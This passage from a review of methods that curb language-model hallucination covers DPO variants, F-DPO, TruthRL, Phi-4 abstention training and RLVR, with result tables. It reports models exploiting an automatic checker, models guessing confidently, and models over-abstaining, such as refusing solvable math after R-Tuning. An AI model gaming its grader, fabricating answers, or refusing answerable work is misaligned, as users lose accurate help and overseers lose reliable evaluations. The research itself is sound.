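| DPO on pairs ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
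| DPO on pairs ranked by confidence | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Compared with SFT, DPO on pairs of answers ranked by their agreement with Wikipedia cut false claims by 61% in biographies and 49% in medical answers. The number of correct claims rose, so refusals or shorter answers can't explain the result. Meta's chat model made more false claims in biographies than the SFT model, but Meta used different training data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

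Ranking by confidence can improve the score while leaving fewer claims in the answers. On the older Llama 1 7B, it raised the share of correct claims in biographies from 57% to 78%, but the average number of correct claims fell from 13.8 to 10.6. On medical questions, the same model made more correct claims but also slightly more false ones.

Training on FActScore could have taught the models to exploit the automatic checker, so Tian and colleagues had people check biographies from Llama 1 7B. The share of correct claims rose from 58% after SFT to 85% after DPO, which indicates that most of the improvement in FActScore was real.

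The benefit probably depends on how much the model knows about its subjects. In the pilot by Lin and colleagues, training on pairs ranked by FActScore improved Llama 2 7B by only 2.5 points. That model started at 39%, compared with 70% for Tian's SFT version. For obscure people, even the best of ten generated biographies may be mostly invented.

*Mask-DPO* (2025) deals with part of this problem by checking each sentence. The model learns only from the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences in the rejected one.

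### Repairing ordinary preference pairs

Developers can also correct the preference data they already have. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, call their version F-DPO. Each answer gets a label h, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the difference is Δh = h_l − h_w. If Δh is negative, the preferred answer is the less factual one, and F-DPO swaps the two. It then trains with

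$$L_{F\text{-}DPO} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here m measures how far training has moved the model toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Standard DPO uses only m. The extra term applies only to pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer, and λ is set to 100 in the main experiments.

Suppose annotators comparing answers to a question about the capital of Australia preferred "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to "Canberra". The Sydney answer has h = 1 and the Canberra answer has h = 0, so Δh is −1 and the two answers are swapped. Canberra becomes the preferred answer, and Δh becomes 1.

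The margin then changes how long training keeps pushing on this pair. The strength of the push is σ(−β(m − λΔh)). With β = 0.1, chosen here for illustration, it works out as follows:

| Progress on the pair, m | Push under standard DPO | Push under F-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

F-DPO's first training step is only twice as strong as standard DPO's. But standard DPO soon stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses, whereas F-DPO keeps widening it at nearly full strength until it is very large. This could increase confident errors, since Huang and colleagues reduced them by limiting the same gap where the model was uncertain.

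GPT-4o-mini labeled the 45,000 pairs in the training set. Some hallucinated answers were made by having a language model insert a few errors into a correct answer. The table shows the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | After standard DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
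| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Standard DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models, which supports the view that ordinary preferences can reward confident errors. All seven models hallucinated less with F-DPO than with standard DPO, and all but Gemma 2 2B hallucinated less than they did before training. Both parts of F-DPO helped Qwen2 7B, whose hallucination rate was 23.8% after standard DPO, 17.6% with swapping alone, 15.0% with the margin alone, and 8.2% with both.

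The smallest model improved by less than a third, while the largest improved by almost 90%. Three training runs of the 1-billion-parameter model with different random seeds gave nearly the same result, so its improvement over standard DPO isn't due to chance.

These gains may well be overstated, because GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the results, without any documents to check against. Its factuality scores also reflected safety. When asked to rate responses to a request to break an agency's encryption, it gave a refusal 9 out of 10 for factuality and a compliant answer 1, on the grounds that the compliant answer promoted illegal acts. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from declining harmful requests.

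On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts scored by the same judge, the changes were much smaller. The rate for Llama 3.2 1B fell from 11.0% to 9.0%, while the rate for Qwen3 8B, which had improved most on the held-out prompts, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. All seven models were already finished chat models, so the experiment shows the effect of adding a factual stage to existing post-training, not the effect of giving an SFT-only model its first preference stage.

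### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It compares this with a two-way reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for either an abstention or a wrong answer.

Their algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In groups of four with one abstention, the abstention's advantage is:

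| Other three answers | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 wrong | 0 | +1.73 |
| 2 wrong, 1 right | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 3 right | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The model stops abstaining under the two-way reward because an abstention never has a positive advantage. Under the three-way reward, an abstention has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the threshold of one half for an error penalty of 1.

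Wei and colleagues trained finished chat models on questions from CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. These are the average results without documents, in percent:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Abstained | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
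| SFT on correct answers | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Two-way reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Three-way reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

SFT on correct answers made both models worse, as expected if many of those answers were new to them. The two-way reward produced the most right answers but also more wrong ones than no further training. With the three-way reward, Llama gave 33 fewer wrong answers and about one fewer right answer per 100 questions, while Qwen gave 48 fewer wrong answers and four fewer right ones.

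The most useful comparison is between the Llama models trained with R-Tuning and with the three-way reward. Both abstained on nearly half of the questions, but the one trained with the reward got 11 more questions right and 13 fewer wrong. Reinforcement learning apparently taught it to judge better when to abstain, not just to abstain more often.

The SFT baseline was weak, though. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the label only if every one was wrong. A question the model got right even once kept the true answer as its label, so training on these labels still encouraged a good deal of guessing. The comparison did not include a method that removes individual unknown claims, such as Recall Rewrite.

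R-Tuning also carried over badly to a different subject. On school math problems, the model abstained 91% of the time, although it had solved 83% of them before R-Tuning. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 85% and abstained on 3%.

The smallest models in the study had 3 billion parameters. Their results are for CRAG questions with up to 50 web pages supplied:

| Model | Right, before | After | Wrong, before | After |
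|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 48.9% | 45.1% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.1% | 38.1% | 45.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.0% | 50.4% | 38.4% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 56.6% | 43.5% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 56.2% | 58.2% | 27.1% | 18.2% |

Errors fell by more than half in both 3-billion-parameter models, so a model of this size can learn from the reward, but Qwen2.5 3B also lost 7 points of accuracy. Because the web pages often contained the answer, we can't tell from these results how well such a small model can learn which questions it can't answer from memory.

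Training on answers from the latest version of the model also seems to matter. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO as well, using pairs that preferred "I don't know" to a wrong answer when the model had failed all 256 attempts at a question. When the model was given documents, its average error rate across the four sets was 54% before training and 51% after DPO. Repeating DPO with new pairs built from the updated model lowered the rate to 32% by the third round, but it rose to 43% in the fourth. With the three-way reward, it was 19%.

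### Phi-4 learns to decline

Microsoft trained Phi-4, a released 14-billion-parameter model, to abstain from questions it could not answer. Without this training, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), the model almost never abstained and would generate a plausible made-up answer to a question such as who the 297th-ranked tennis player is.

The developers ran the model several times on each of a set of trivia questions to estimate how often it was right. For every question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a refusal and an impossible variant. For example, a question about when Amelia Earhart crossed the Atlantic could become one about an unknown Edgar Greenwood. These went into both training stages:

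- In SFT, the example answer was the correct one if the model was usually right, and a refusal if it was usually wrong. The impossible variants always got a refusal.
- In DPO, a correct answer beat a refusal if the model was sometimes right, and a refusal beat a wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong.

In the DPO pairs for a question the model gets right half the time, a correct answer ranked above a refusal and a refusal above a wrong answer, as in TruthRL. Each pair used only the first five tokens of the answers. These pairs and the safety data together made up 1–5% of the DPO data.

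OSS Report's *phi 4* reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short, obscure factual questions, wrong answers fell from 90% in the base model to 15.8% in the finished one, while questions not attempted rose from 3.2% to 81.1%. The remainder, the right answers, fell from 6.8% to 3.1%. Phi-4 avoided about 20 errors for every right answer it lost. It had learned no new facts, and about five in six of the answers it still gave were wrong.

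The base model still has the higher SimpleQA F-score, at 6.9 against 5.2 when calculated from these rates. Microsoft's researchers accepted a lower benchmark score because they considered the new behavior better for users.

The published rates don't separate the effect of the SFT examples from that of the DPO pairs. The training also didn't prevent hallucination on every kind of request. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* reports that when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible but made-up name, the model sometimes still invents a biography.

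### Rewards that teach a model never to abstain

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers (RLVR) can make models less likely to decline unanswerable questions. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition math problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and any other response earned 0. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterward. RLVR had a similar effect on Tülu 3.

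To remedy this, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for instance by deleting a necessary number. Only "I don't know" earned the point on these problems. The table shows how often the models declined unanswerable questions after each kind of training.

| Model | Math: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Factual: ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
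|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (base) | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |

The larger models changed greatly, but they usually lost a few points on solvable math problems. The smallest model barely learned to abstain until unanswerable problems made up 30% of the data, at which point its refusal rate jumped to about 90%.

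The reward offers a possible explanation. Let q be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and p its chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Declining earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q)p, so declining pays only if

$$p < \frac{q}{1-q}$$

A model that can't tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones has to rely on their overall shares. It should decline only when p is below 11% if 10% of the problems are unanswerable, or below 43% if 30% are. A small model that is slow to detect missing information would therefore gain little from trying to decline at the 10% share. Its accuracy on solvable problems held up at 30%, so it must eventually have learned to recognize many of the altered problems.

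The near-perfect results on factual questions are limited evidence because all of those questions were unanswerable, such as where all aliens are located, and a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy only on math. Their reward also gives no credit for "I don't know" on an answerable problem, so it teaches a model to detect flaws in a question rather than gaps in its own knowledge.

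### Rewards that teach a model to abstain too much

Training can just as easily make a model abstain too often. When Wei and colleagues gave half a point for abstaining instead of none, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 34% of CRAG questions instead of 24%. It made about four fewer errors per 100 questions but also gave six fewer right answers. Deducting half a point for abstaining instead led to one more right answer and seven or eight more wrong ones.

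A poor grader did far more damage. When the researchers used a simple rule instead of a language model to grade answers during training, the trained model answered 3.6% of questions incorrectly and almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest.

Rigid rules often reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which would explain the collapse. If the grader rejects a share g of the right answers, an answer with probability p of being right earns on average 2p(1 − g) − 1. Answering then pays only if

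$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-g)}$$

If the grader rejects a quarter of the right answers, the threshold for answering rises from one half to two thirds. If it rejects half, the threshold is 1 and the model should never answer. Accepting false answers encourages the model to guess, so either kind of grading error can ruin the training.

### Cost, and combining rewards with better SFT data

Filtering SFT data is the cheapest approach. Recall Rewrite needed about 3,500 human-written answers and $44 for GPT-5 mini. Ranking biographies requires only a list of names, but a person or an automated system must check the claims. Tian and colleagues automated the checking because their 2,960 training biographies would have cost almost $12,000 to check by hand, at the roughly $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid.

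F-DPO needs more pairs, but each pair needs only two yes-or-no labels. Its training ran on at most four graphics cards. Qwen2.5 14B had a hallucination rate of 5.0% when trained on a quarter of the data, and 1.2% when trained on either half or all of it. Half the data, about 22,000 pairs, therefore seems to be enough for that model.

Reinforcement learning needs more computing power because the model must keep writing new answers. Shi and colleagues report about 70 hours on a single A100 graphics card, or the equivalent, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 150 hours for those with 7 or 8 billion. But developers don't have to find out beforehand which questions the model can answer. When Wei and colleagues added that information to the three-way reward, the results got slightly worse, perhaps because the information went out of date as the model changed.

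Phi-4's training combined SFT and preference data aimed at abstention, and Lin and colleagues combined SFT and preference training, both aimed at factuality, in a 70-billion-parameter model. Chaduvula and colleagues tested SFT and F-DPO separately and together on Qwen2.5 14B, using multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. The original model scored 50.0%. SFT on factually correct answers lowered this to 39.3%, F-DPO alone raised it to 58.5%, and SFT followed by F-DPO reached 56.1%.

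The SFT step did not help on this test. But an answer can be factually correct and still contain facts the model doesn't know, and TruthfulQA is a poor test of whether a model invents facts. None of these studies starts with a small model fine-tuned only on facts it already knows and then rewards it for accuracy, so we don't know whether the gains from the two methods would add up.
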